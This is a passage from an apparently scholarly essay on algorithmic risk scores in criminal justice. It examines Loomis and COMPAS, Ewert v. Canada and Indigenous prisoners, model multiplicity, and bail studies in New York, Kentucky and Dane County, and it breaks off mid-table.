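Prosecutors in La Crosse County charged Loomis with five offences, alleging that he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis said he had driven it only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other three but had them "read in", which meant the judge could still consider them at sentencing.

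The presentence report included COMPAS scores that put Loomis at high risk on all three scales (pretrial, general and violent reoffending). It also included a warning that the scores were not intended to determine the severity of a sentence or whether to imprison someone. The prosecutor nevertheless urged the judge to use them in sentencing. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk assessment. The judge imposed sentences totaling eleven years, six in prison and five under supervision, out of a possible seventeen and a half.

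Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about imprisonment, and that the judge did not know whether the software had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge replied that the sentence would have been exactly the same without the scores.

### The right not to be sentenced on false information

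Loomis's main claim drew on a right that goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Townsend v. Burke* (1948). Townsend had no lawyer when he pleaded guilty in Pennsylvania to two robberies and two burglaries. At sentencing, the judge read out a record that included a charge a magistrate had dismissed and two offences of which courts had found Townsend not guilty. The judge gave him ten to twenty years. The Supreme Court reversed because the sentence rested on "materially untrue" assumptions about his record, which a lawyer could have corrected.

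Justice Jackson, writing for the majority, kept this right narrow. The length of the sentence did not violate due process, and even a wrong decision may satisfy due process if it follows a "scrupulous and diligent search for truth". The state therefore owes defendants care in establishing the facts but does not guarantee a correct result. In *United States v. Tucker* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule to a bank robber whose record included convictions that were invalid because he had had no lawyer.

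In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), a jury convicted Gardner of murdering his wife and recommended life imprisonment, but the judge sentenced him to death, relying partly on a presentence report with a confidential section that Gardner could not see. Florida argued that people speak more freely to investigators who promise secrecy. Justice Stevens answered, in an opinion joined by two other justices, that such promises also encourage gossip. He concluded that the state had denied Gardner due process by using information Gardner had "no opportunity to deny or explain", and the U.S. Supreme Court set aside the death sentence. Gardner did not have to prove that anything in the confidential section was false. A Wisconsin appeals court later applied the same reasoning to lesser sentences.

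### Three claims and three answers

Loomis argued that COMPAS put him in Gardner's position. Northpointe treated its formula as a trade secret, so he could see his scores but not how the software had weighted the facts behind them. The Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that he and the judge had received the same report. The report listed 21 questions and answers, which recorded 12 earlier arrests, four new charges or arrests while on probation, and at least five returns to custody while on parole. Loomis could check those answers and argue that other facts made the scores wrong.

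Loomis also argued that using a COMPAS score violated his right to an individualized sentence, because the scores are based on data about groups. The court agreed that letting a score decide a sentence would raise a due process problem. It quoted an example from the state's Department of Corrections, in which a person who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age, and has failed under supervision will score medium or high for risk of violence even if they have never committed a violent offence. But the court reasoned that a judge who weighs the score alongside other evidence has more information to help fit the sentence to the person.

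His remaining claim was that COMPAS took gender into account. The state said the software only compared men with other men. Loomis said nobody knew exactly how it used gender, but he believed it treated being male as a risk factor. The court could not determine who was right because the formula was secret, but it held that the answer did not matter. It reasoned that men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored gender would misjudge both, and that using gender "promotes accuracy".

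That reasoning does not fit the state's account very well. If men have higher totals on average, comparing Loomis only with men would have lowered his score. A man and a woman with the same score would then pose different risks, which would make the score harder for a judge to interpret. Loomis did not bring an equal protection claim, which might have been stronger. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21, although the state had statistics about young men's drinking.

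### Warnings and limits

The Wisconsin court allowed judges to use COMPAS scores to divert low-risk offenders from prison, help assess whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, and set the terms of that supervision. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. A score also cannot be the deciding factor in whether supervision would be safe, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

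The court required every presentence report with a COMPAS score to list these limits and five warnings:

- The company has relied on trade secrecy to withhold how it calculates the scores.
- The scores identify high-risk groups and cannot pick out a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk.
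- The software compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

The limits are hard to apply. Deciding that someone cannot live safely in the community often amounts to deciding on prison, but the court let scores inform only the first decision. The judge in Loomis's case had cited the risk assessment as a reason for ruling out probation. The court relied partly on the judge's later assurance about the sentence when it concluded that the judge had given the assessment little or no weight. A judge could give the same assurance after almost any sentence, and a defendant would find it very hard to disprove.

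Two justices who agreed with the result wrote separately. Chief Justice Roggensack stressed that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Justice Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS worked and had received few answers, although the court had refused to let Northpointe submit a brief. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

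### What "accurate information" meant

The Wisconsin court mainly asked whether the facts in the report were true and whether Loomis could check them. Citron's 40 percent error figure instead measures how often the resulting predictions fail. All 21 answers could have been correct while the scores badly overstated Loomis's risk. Checking the answers might not even catch the error in *Townsend*, because COMPAS asks how many times a person has been arrested, and an arrest that ended in an acquittal can count towards a truthful answer.

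The court reviewed research on prediction, but the results conflicted. A New York study found COMPAS's accuracy satisfactory. A 2007 review for California's prison department found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A 2010 study found that the general scale met the usual standard but the violence scale did not. The justices said they could not evaluate this research, and left the problem to sentencing judges by requiring the warnings. They set no maximum error rate. A judge who reads that studies have "raised questions" about the scores still does not know how much to discount them.

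### Risk and the deserved sentence

Loomis had pleaded guilty, so "falsely accused" describes his complaint about COMPAS poorly. It better fits his dispute over the drive-by shooting, which the judge treated as a serious aggravating factor although Loomis denied taking part and no jury had convicted him of it. The judge found the prosecution's account more consistent with the facts, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court approved. If Loomis was telling the truth, a false accusation about his past counted against him at sentencing, and a better risk score would not have corrected it.

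The objection to using risk at sentencing is that it may lengthen a deserved punishment because of crimes the person has not committed. Retributivists hold that a sentence should reflect how blameworthy the crime was, so a 20-year-old and a 50-year-old who are equally to blame for similar burglaries should receive similar sentences. The Wisconsin court partly agreed, quoting the psychologists John Monahan and Jennifer Skeem, who wrote that courts should not use risk to give offenders "more time than they morally deserve".

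However, punishment has other recognised purposes, including rehabilitation and keeping dangerous people away from the public. A judge who pursues them needs some estimate of future behaviour. Without a risk score, the judge will probably rely on intuition, which is even harder for a defendant to check.

Limiting retributivism, which the law professor Norval Morris developed in the 1970s, combines the two views. Morris thought desert is too imprecise to determine a single correct sentence but rules out sentences that are clearly too harsh or too lenient. Within the remaining range, a judge may consider risk. If a burglary deserves three to six years, a low-risk burglar could receive three and a high-risk one six, but nobody could receive seven, however dangerous they seemed.

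On this view, a wrong high-risk label does not lead to undeserved punishment, so it is much less like convicting an innocent person. But it can still lead to needless imprisonment. If judges added three years to the sentences of 100 burglars labeled high-risk, and 40 of them would not have been arrested again, those 40 would serve a total of 120 extra years without preventing any arrests.

Von Hirsch, a leading defender of desert-based sentencing, objected that people who commit equally serious crimes deserve equally severe punishments. Two sentences can both fall within a tolerable range and still be unfair relative to each other. Limiting retributivism also needs a ceiling based on desert, and the legal maximum may be far higher. It is not obvious that Loomis could have deserved seventeen and a half years for fleeing an officer and taking a car. When the legal range is that wide, a high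 score can lead a judge to impose a sentence that is harsher than the person deserves but still within the statutory limit.

COMPAS also treats youth as a sign of higher risk, although many people think it makes an offender less blameworthy. In 2014 the US attorney general, Eric Holder, supported using risk tools to prepare prisoners for release but warned against basing sentences on education, social background or neighbourhood. Using low scores to keep people out of prison avoids much of this difficulty, because a mistake does not add to anyone's punishment. People with high scores may still resent being treated differently.

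### Citron and the chance to challenge a score

On the day of the ruling, Citron criticised the court for treating a check of Loomis's criminal history as an adequate way to challenge his scores. Loomis knew his history, but the defence did not know how much it counted towards the scores.

Suppose a defendant shows that two of the 12 arrests on the form belong to someone else. Correcting the form could move the defendant from high to medium risk if each arrest adds a full point to the score, but it would change nothing if arrests beyond the tenth add no points. Without knowing the weights, the defendant cannot tell the judge which is true. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, faced this problem when he found a mistake in the COMPAS assessment used against him in a parole decision. The law professor Rebecca Wexler reported in *Code of Silence* (2017) that he could not show how much the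 mistake had affected his score.

Citron told ProPublica that the whole point of due process was accuracy, but she takes a broader view in her legal writing. Her article *Technological Due Process* (2008) concerned automated government decisions in general. *Artificial Intelligence, Due Process, and Criminal Sentencing* (Villasenor and Foggo, 2020) quotes her warning that some systems "adjudicate in secret" while others keep no records that would let anyone review their decisions. In *The Scored Society* (2014), Citron and the law professor Frank Pasquale proposed that regulators test scoring systems for fairness and accuracy, and that people have a meaningful chance to challenge scores that misclassify them. A tool could pass those tests and still misclassify a particular person, so the chance to challenge its score would still matter.

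Even if such challenges matter only because they reveal mistakes, the case for secrecy is weak. *Constitutional Dimensions of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Brenner, Gersen and colleagues, 2020) cites a Dartmouth study in which a simple model using only age and the number of earlier offences predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS. Abrahamson cited another study in which gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests predicted it equally well. A court could therefore probably switch to a public formula without losing much accuracy.

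Villasenor and Foggo propose that a court could let the defence examine the formula and data under a protective order that forbids disclosing them, so companies could keep their trade secrets. The agency would also have to save a copy of the algorithm and the data used for each assessment, and the tool would have to treat people with nearly identical profiles consistently over time. The proposal would answer most of Loomis's complaint about secrecy, but only for defendants whose lawyers could find and pay someone to analyse the software.

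### Indiana, Kansas and later cases

The Wisconsin court took some of its limits on the use of risk scores from the Indiana Supreme Court's *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010). The trial judge had told Malenchik that his risk of reoffending was "quite high" according to two questionnaires, the LSI-R, which assesses risks and needs, and the SASSI, which screens for substance dependence. Malenchik objected that nobody had shown the tools to be scientifically reliable. The Indiana Supreme Court let judges consider the results when deciding how someone should serve a sentence, but not as aggravating or mitigating circumstances. According to The Indiana Lawyer's *Justices say sentencing scores can be used*, the court stressed that the tests should not replace the judge's decision on sentence length.

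This rule also stops defendants from benefiting from a low score. In a companion case, summarised in the Indiana Office of Court Services' *J.S. v. State* (2010), a person convicted of child molesting argued that the trial judge should have treated a relatively low LSI-R score as a reason for leniency. The court disagreed and upheld the eight-year sentence. Indiana's rule protects people from longer sentences based on wrongly high scores, but it also rules out some shorter sentences for people with low scores. Wisconsin's rule, which lets judges use low scores to divert people from prison, is more useful to anyone who hopes better predictions will reduce imprisonment.

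In *State v Walls* (Kansas Court of Appeals, 2017), a trial judge relied on John Keith Walls's LSI-R assessment in setting the conditions of his probation but refused to let him see it. Walls argued that this denied him due process, and the appeals court vacated the sentence and sent the case back. His position was close to Gardner's, although far less was at stake. Walls had less information than Loomis, who had seen the answers on his form and wanted the formula as well, so the two decisions do not conflict. The *Walls* opinion is unpublished, which limits its value as precedent.

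Brenner and colleagues describe several later challenges. In 2018 the Iowa Supreme Court declined, for procedural reasons, to decide the due process question in two cases. In 2019 a Michigan appeals court upheld the use of COMPAS at sentencing because the trial judge was free to decide how much weight to give it. A prisoner in Wisconsin claimed instead that officials had violated equal protection by using COMPAS for parole while knowing that it was biased against African Americans and refusing to pay for a corrected version. In March 2020 a federal judge distinguished this claim from Loomis's and refused to dismiss it at that stage. However, alleging knowing use falls short of alleging the discriminatory purpose that *Feeney* requires.

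### Seventy-eight formulas and one prisoner

Publishing the formula would not answer every objection, because another formula might be just as accurate and give the same person a different label. Researchers call this model multiplicity. For example, two formulas that each misclassify 30 of 100 people are both 70 percent accurate. They agree about everyone if they misclassify the same 30 people, but disagree about 60 if the people they misclassify have no one in common.

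Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, measured how often this happens with real prisoners. They studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to inform decisions about parole, prison conditions and rehabilitation. Their data covered 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019. They counted someone as a reoffender if the person committed a crime within five years of release and returned to prison for it, a stricter test than rearrest.

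Singh and Castillo built new points formulas from the earlier releases and tested them on the 1,881 releases from 2019, 29 percent of which ended in a return. In every formula, progress in rehabilitation could lower a person's score but never raise it. They kept 78 formulas whose error on the earlier data was within one percentage point of the best they had found. The error rates of these formulas also differed little between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. The weights varied considerably from one formula to another.

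Two formulas picked at random gave the same label to a randomly chosen person 91 percent of the time. All 78 formulas agreed about nearly 70 percent of the people in the test. For the other 30 percent or so, roughly 560 people, at least one formula disagreed, and most of these people were close to the cutoff. Singh and Castillo also derived the lowest agreement mathematically possible for a given error rate. If 78 formulas are each wrong about 35 percent of people, average agreement could be as low as 54 percent, so 91 percent is high.

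The result supports both sides to some extent. Most people would get the same label from all 78 formulas, although all 78 can make the same mistake. For the remaining 560, the label could depend on which formula the prison adopted, and overall accuracy provides almost no reason to prefer one formula over another. Adding more formulas could only increase that number. Earlier studies of COMPAS data found more disagreement, perhaps because they put fewer conditions on the models, so the Catalan figure may not apply elsewhere.

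Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the formulas produces, on the principle that doubt should favour the defendant. They compare this to a built-in appeal, because prisoners who cannot see the formula automatically get the result of a successful objection. The table compares the rule with the current tool and with the average of ten new formulas, each used alone. Singh and Castillo built these ten before looking for smaller gaps between groups.

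| Measure in the 2019 test | Current RisCanvi | Average single formula | Lowest of 78 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 71.5% | 64.6% | 71.2% |
| False-positive rate | 5.2% | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| False-negative rate | 84.3% | 17.0% | 31.1% |

Compared with a single formula, the lowest-score rule would wrongly label just over 200 fewer people as likely to return to prison, but would miss nearly 80 more who did return. It is therefore an improvement unless a missed return is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a wrong label. Singh and Castillo attribute its success partly to most people not returning, and partly to their training data, which left out recently released people who had stayed out of prison. They tested the rule against averaging the formulas and against picking one at random, but not against raising the cutoff for everyone, which might have had a similar effect.

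The current tool and the lowest-score rule have almost the same overall accuracy, but the rule would correctly identify about 300 more people who returned and wrongly label about 300 more as likely to return. A parole board choosing between them would have to decide whether it is worse to miss someone who will return or to wrongly label someone who won't.

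## Ewert v. Canada: a duty of accuracy without a finding of discrimination

In *Loomis*, nobody had validated COMPAS for Wisconsin, and the court responded by requiring a warning. Two years later, in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada faced a similar gap in the evidence and held that the prison service had broken the law by failing to do the research. The decision rests on a statute about prisoners, not on due process, but the court treated the accuracy of a risk score as a legal duty.

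### Five tools and eighteen years of complaints

Jeffrey Ewert is Métis, a member of one of Canada's Indigenous peoples. He is serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder, after strangling and sexually assaulting two women in 1984. He challenged five tools that the Correctional Service of Canada, which runs the federal prisons, used to assess prisoners:

- The Hare Psychopathy Checklist-Revised tests for psychopathy, and staff also use it to estimate the risk of reoffending.
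- The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide and the Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide estimate the risk of violent reoffending.
- The Static-99 estimates the probability of sexual and violent reoffending.
- The Violence Risk Scale – Sex Offender rates the risk of sexual reoffending and helps staff plan treatment.

Developers had built and tested these tools mostly on non-Indigenous people. The prison service considered results from some of the tools when it set Ewert's security level, refused him escorted absences and decided whether to recommend parole.

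Ewert first complained in April 2000. The service admitted that it knew of no research validating the tools for Indigenous prisoners and promised to get an independent opinion, but never did. In 2005 it closed his complaint because it was reviewing its tools, and the courts then dismissed his legal challenge as premature because of that review. When his second case came to trial a decade later, there was no evidence that the service had finished the review.

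At trial, the psychologist Stephen Hart testified that cultural differences probably made the tools work differently for Indigenous people, at least to some degree. He could not say whether the bias was small enough to tolerate or profound. The government's expert, Marnie Rice, testified that the tools were valid and free of cultural bias, but the judge gave her evidence little weight. The outcome then depended on who should bear the consequences of Hart's uncertainty.

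### What the statute requires

Section 24(1) of the Corrections and Conditional Release Act requires the service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that any information it uses about an offender is "as accurate, up to date and complete as possible". The government argued that this covered only record-keeping, so the service had to write down test scores correctly but did not have to check the tests.

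Justice Wagner, writing for seven of the nine judges, disagreed. In ordinary language, a finding that someone is likely to be violent is information about that person, and the section covers "any" information. When Parliament wanted to limit a neighbouring section to certain kinds of information, it listed them. The government had also defended the tests as more objective than staff's impressions because researchers can validate them. Wagner thought this was all the more reason to require the service to make sure the tests were accurate.

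The government's last argument was that a risk score cannot be accurate or inaccurate, only better or worse at predicting. Wagner replied that the duty then means taking steps to rely on scores that predict well rather than poorly. He added that a tool that works badly for a group may understate its members' risk and endanger the public. The Canadian duty therefore covers both overestimates and underestimates of risk and does not say how to weigh one against the other, whereas the accuracy argument gives priority to avoiding false positives.

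The Federal Court of Appeal had ruled against Ewert because he had not proved that the tools produced false results, or were likely to. The Supreme Court held that he had to show only that the service had failed to take reasonable steps, and the evidence for that was strong. The service had known about the concerns since 2000. It had studied other tools and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners. Research on these five tools would have been difficult but feasible, and the service had done none.

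Wagner found further support in section 4(g) of the Act, which requires prison policies to respect cultural differences and respond to the needs of Indigenous people. He read it as an instruction to pursue substantive equality, which can mean treating people differently because their circumstances differ. He therefore took equality into account in deciding what counted as a reasonable step.

The Court declared that the service had breached its duty. If the service wanted to keep using the tools, it had to study whether and to what extent they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners. Depending on the results, it might have to change how it used them for this group or stop using them for this group altogether. The declaration did not ban the tools or overturn any decision about Ewert.

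### The dissent

Justice Rowe, joined by Justice Côté, thought that "information" in section 24(1) meant facts such as a prisoner's age, criminal record or part in a fight. The next subsection lets prisoners ask for corrections to such information, and he saw no reason to give the word a different meaning in each subsection. On his reading, the service would breach its duty if it recorded a score in the 98th percentile as the 89th, but not if the test itself predicted badly. The court in *Loomis* took a similar approach, mainly asking whether the answers on the form were true.

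Rowe accepted that prisoners could challenge a bad test, but said they should file a grievance and then ask a court to review the particular decision. Ewert had already tried that for years without getting an answer, so Rowe's alternative looks weak in this case.

His practical questions are harder to dismiss. He asked how well a tool must predict before it counts as accurate, and whether the service must test it separately for Métis prisoners, for women, or for people who live on reserves. Each subdivision leaves fewer people to study, so the results become less certain. The majority set no numerical standard and let the next steps depend on the research.

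### Why the constitutional claims failed

Ewert also relied on the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which is part of the constitution. Section 7 allows the state to restrict a person's liberty only in accordance with "principles of fundamental justice", and one of these forbids arbitrary restrictions. The trial judge had found the use of the tools arbitrary because nobody had shown that they were accurate for Indigenous prisoners.

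All nine Supreme Court judges rejected this claim. A practice is arbitrary in this sense only if it has no rational connection to its purpose, which here was to predict reoffending. A tool can predict less well for Indigenous prisoners and still predict better than chance, and Hart's evidence did not rule that out. Ewert also asked the Court to recognise a new principle, that the state must obey the law, but the Court found he had not argued for it in enough detail.

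Section 15 of the Charter guarantees equality. Unlike the US Equal Protection Clause, it does not require proof that anyone meant to discriminate, but Ewert still needed evidence of a discriminatory effect. He had shown that the tools might be less accurate for Indigenous prisoners, but not that they overstated those prisoners' risk or that anyone received harsher treatment as a result.

The same uncertainty therefore helped Ewert's statutory claim and defeated his Charter claim. The results are legally consistent because the two claims required proof of different things, but they are uncomfortable because the research the service failed to do might have given Ewert the evidence he needed for his equality claim.

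### Valid for a group, but with unequal errors

A tool is valid for a group if its scores distinguish members who reoffend from members who do not, and if the risks it reports match the group's actual reoffending rates. A tool can be valid for every group and still have error rates that differ between groups.

Suppose a tool labels 320 of 1,000 Indigenous men and 200 of 1,000 white men high risk. In both groups, 40 percent of the men labelled high risk and 5 percent of those labelled low risk reoffend.

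| | Indigenous men | White men |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, reoffended | 128 of 320 (40%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Low risk, reoffended | 34 of 680 (5%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| Base rate | 16.2% | 12.0% |
| False-positive rate | 22.9% (192 of 838) | 13.6% (120 of 880) |
| False-negative rate | 21.0% (34 of 162) | 33.3% (40 of 120) |

The tool is valid for both groups because its labels accurately indicate risk in each. It fails error-rate equality, as expected from the impossibility results when base rates differ. A lottery that labelled a fifth of each group high risk would satisfy error-rate equality, with a false-positive rate of 20 percent and a false-negative rate of 80 percent in both groups. But it would not be valid, because its labels would be unrelated to anyone's risk.

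*Ewert* requires the service to investigate validity and does not mention equal error rates. A future claimant could still argue for them, because Wagner wrote that the service may have to change how it uses a tool so that Indigenous prisoners "are not prejudiced". It remains open whether a higher false-positive rate counts as prejudice if the tool is valid.

### Testing the tools after 2018

Public Safety Canada's *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals with a History* summarises a study by Lee, Hanson and Blais of 653 Indigenous and 1,560 white men convicted of sexual crimes, all of whom officials had already classed as high-risk or high-needs. Over five years, 16.2 percent of the Indigenous men and 11.9 percent of the white men committed another sexual offence. The Static-99R, a revised version of one of Ewert's five tools, had an AUC of 0.66 for Indigenous men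 and 0.72 for white men over ten years, and the risks it predicted for Indigenous men matched the rates observed. The researchers concluded that the evidence justified using it.

They reached the opposite conclusion about a related tool, the Static-2002R, which had an AUC of 0.61 for Indigenous men and overestimated their reoffending. The sample included only 101 Indigenous men, too few to distinguish 0.61 from 0.66 with any confidence. Rowe's question of how valid is valid enough therefore had no clear answer, even for two similar tools. Hanson had helped develop the original Static-99, so an independent replication would be useful.

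Later audits and studies focused on a different instrument, the Custody Rating Scale, which recommends minimum, medium or maximum security for every new federal prisoner. The Auditor General of Canada's *Systemic Barriers* (2022) reported that the service had not validated the scale since 2012 and had never validated it for Black prisoners. Between April 2018 and December 2021, the service initially placed 11 percent of Indigenous men and 15 percent of Black men in maximum security, compared with 6 percent of white men.

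The scale was only partly responsible for the gap between Indigenous and other prisoners, because staff overrode its recommendation in 30 percent of all assessments. When it recommended minimum security, staff chose a higher level for 46 percent of Indigenous men and 33 percent of non-Indigenous men. Staff may sometimes have known about dangers that the scale missed, but the auditors examined 20 files in which staff had raised an Indigenous prisoner's level and found that staff had not considered in any of them whether culturally appropriate options could reduce the risk, although policy required it. Public Safety Canada's *What We Know and Don’t Know About Risk Assessment with Offenders* cites research showing that structured assessments predict better than unstructured ones. Abandoning the tools could therefore leave Indigenous prisoners more exposed to the judgements behind these overrides.

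In June 2019 Parliament changed the law on how the service assesses Indigenous prisoners' risk. Staff may consider systemic and background factors, such as the effects of dispossession, only if these could lower the assessed risk. Unlike the duty of accuracy, this rule favours the prisoner.

The Correctional Service of Canada then tested the Custody Rating Scale again. *Revalidation of the Custody Rating Scale for Indigenous Men Offenders* (McKendy, Woodard and Keown, 2023) used the records of 5,967 Indigenous men starting new sentences and 2,023 returning to prison after their release was revoked. It reported AUCs for predicting incidents in prison of 0.70 for the first group and 0.58, not much better than guessing, for the second.

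Even the better figure doesn't address Ewert's main worry. If the scale added ten points to every Indigenous man's score, their ranking, and therefore the AUC, would stay the same, but more of them would go to maximum security. To detect such a bias, researchers would have to compare incident rates among Indigenous and other prisoners with the same scores. The outcome is also a doubtful measure of dangerousness, because McKendy and colleagues counted men recorded as victims of an incident as well as those recorded as instigators. Prisoners with high scores also go to stricter prisons, where staff may record more incidents.

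Some critics want more than validation of existing tools. The Yellowhead Institute (2024), a First Nations-led research centre, argues that these tools take an exclusively Western approach and that some risk factors may apply only to Indigenous people, or matter more for them, because of colonialism. A tool could pass a validity test without including such factors, but researchers would have to show that adding them improved its predictions or helped staff choose better treatment. The service was developing an Indigenous-informed assessment process at the time of the 2022 audit. One of its officials told members of Parliament in February 2023 that this work would take about two years (transcript on openparliament.ca).

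Sinclair (2026), in *Indigenous offenders need a new path to justice*, quotes Department of Justice figures showing that Indigenous adults still make up 32 to 33 percent of people in federal custody, though they are 4 to 5 percent of Canada's population. These figures do not show how much risk tools contribute to this disparity, since policing, sentencing and parole decisions also affect who is in prison.

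### Bail and sentencing

Section 24(1) binds the federal prison service, but not police, bail courts or sentencing judges. The reasoning in *Ewert* is easier to extend to them than the duty. Under that reasoning, evidence that a tool works for one population is not enough to justify using it on another. The Alberta Court of Appeal has already taken up the issue in a sentencing case, *R. v. Natomagan*, where it repeated the trial judge's remark in the Federal Court's *Ewert v. Canada (Attorney General) et al* (2015) that a risk score sticks to an offender "like a branding". A sentencing judge who follows this reasoning could give an untested score little weight, or ask for evidence that it works for people like the defendant.

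An American defendant could ask for a validation study as an additional safeguard under *Mathews*. The study's cost per case is low because one study serves every later defendant.

Testing before use matters more at bail, because the defendant has not been convicted and the decision comes quickly. Ewert waited 18 years for a ruling. Hill and Wolfe argue in *Ewert v. Canada* that only cases like his show outsiders some of how the prison service makes such decisions, and few people facing a short detention could bring one. Validation is also harder at bail, because detention hides some errors.

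Global News' *Lethbridge Polytechnic creating new projects to strengthen bail risk assessments* describes a bail tool that a researcher in Alberta is developing to support police recommendations to prosecutors and judges. Section 24(1) would not require anyone to test it on Indigenous defendants first. Some agencies do such tests anyway, including the Government of British Columbia, which evaluated its own risk and needs assessment separately for Indigenous clients and found that it predicted reoffending well for them.

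## Kentucky, Dane County and Virginia: whether scores reduce imprisonment

The sixth premise of the accuracy argument is that more accurate risk scores would reduce needless imprisonment. A court could validate its tool to the standard in *Ewert* and still jail the same people, because judges make the final decisions and may see no reason to change them. Economists first estimated what a city could gain if an algorithm made the decisions. Later studies in Kentucky, Wisconsin and Virginia measured what happened when judges received scores but could ignore them.

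### The New York City simulation

There was good reason to think judges predict reoffending badly. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) describes a study from the late 1970s in which judges in Essex County, New Jersey, recorded how likely they thought 960 defendants were to reoffend. Twenty years later, the correlation between those predictions and what the defendants had done was about 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

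*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared New York City's bail judges with an algorithm that used gradient boosted trees, a machine-learning method that builds decision trees in sequence and fits each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones. The main outcome was whether the defendant failed to appear in court.

To estimate the errors that detention hides, the researchers used the fact that New York assigned cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose two judges each receive 100 defendants, and random assignment makes the two groups alike on average. The lenient judge releases 85 and the strict judge releases 70. Court records show how the lenient judge's 85 behaved. The researchers rank those 85 by the algorithm's predicted risk and remove the 15 riskiest, which leaves 70, as many as the strict judge released. If fewer of these 70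 missed court than of the strict judge's 70, the algorithm made a better choice of whom to detain. This comparison doesn't require guessing how anyone in jail would have behaved. In New York, the most lenient fifth of judges released nearly 25 percentage points more defendants than the strictest fifth, a gap wide enough to make such comparisons.

This method cannot cover the defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained. For them, Kleinberg and colleagues ran simulations under different assumptions about how much riskier they were than released people with similar records.

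In a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, the algorithm reduced crime, which here meant mainly missed court dates, by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people. It could instead jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in crime, though some of those it jailed would have been people the judges released. This is the most persuasive form of the sixth premise. The simulation showed reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime, and the racial disparity in jailing could shrink at the same time.

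The additional people whom strict judges detained came from the whole range of predicted risk, not just from the riskiest of those whom lenient judges released. Judges also seemed to put too much weight on the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge, and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. Even a model trained to imitate the judges did better than they did, probably because it copied their usual practice without their day-to-day inconsistency.

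Ashesh Rambachan's *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024) reanalyzed the same records with weaker assumptions about what the judges were trying to achieve. It found that at least 20 percent of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing those judges' decisions with an algorithm's where the mistakes occurred improved on human judgement alone, but whether replacing every decision would be better depended on how one weighed jail against misconduct.

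The New York estimates are now useful mostly as a record of what seemed possible. They assume that judges always follow the algorithm, which courts that adopted risk scores did not require.

### Kentucky after the 2011 law

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Release without money bail became the default for defendants with low or moderate scores, though a judge could depart from it by giving a reason. Megan Stevenson studied the results in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using records of more than a million criminal cases.

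Kentucky judges considerably changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only a little. Some defendants who were no longer asked for bail would have paid it and been released anyway, so the number released rose by less than the number asked for money fell. The change also faded as judges gradually returned to their old habits. More defendants missed court, and more were rearrested before trial. Kentucky therefore achieved neither of the results simulated for New York: less jailing without more crime, or less crime without more jailing.

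In a 2018 brief for the American Constitution Society, Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac calculated that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed the recommendations in every case. Almost none of that increase occurred, because judges departed from the recommendations.

Albright (2024) found a larger response by comparing borderline cases in Kentucky, where some defendants had a recommendation for lenient bail and otherwise comparable defendants did not. The recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 50 percent. This is compatible with Stevenson's small overall effect, because it concerns only borderline cases and because lenient bail is not the same as release.

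Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects the judge's reputation. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, the judge can point out that the official tool advised release. That would partly offset the career incentive to detain that von Hirsch described. If Albright is right, a score can reduce detention without giving the judge any new information about the defendant. This supports the sixth premise less than it seems to, because the effect would then come from the official advice and might be much the same if the prediction behind it were mediocre.

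### The randomised trial in Dane County

In a before-and-after comparison, some other change can look like the effect of a score. Dane County, Wisconsin, provided a cleaner test, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the first field randomised trial of a risk assessment's effect on judges. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports that a court employee numbered each case in order of arrival, and that the number determined whether the judge at the first hearing would see the Public Safety Assessment. Cases entered the trial over 30 months between 2017 and 2019.

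The trial randomised only whether the judge received the report. In every case, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and the defence lawyer sometimes described the person's job, family and time in the area. State law also directed the judge to consider such ties. The report came with an overall recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, meaning release on a promise to return. A local formula derived the recommendation from the three PSA scores and other considerations.

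Imai and colleagues found little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on how defendants behaved afterwards. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) later analysed a slightly updated set of 1,891 cases. The table is calculated from that paper's counts.

| | Report withheld | Report shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
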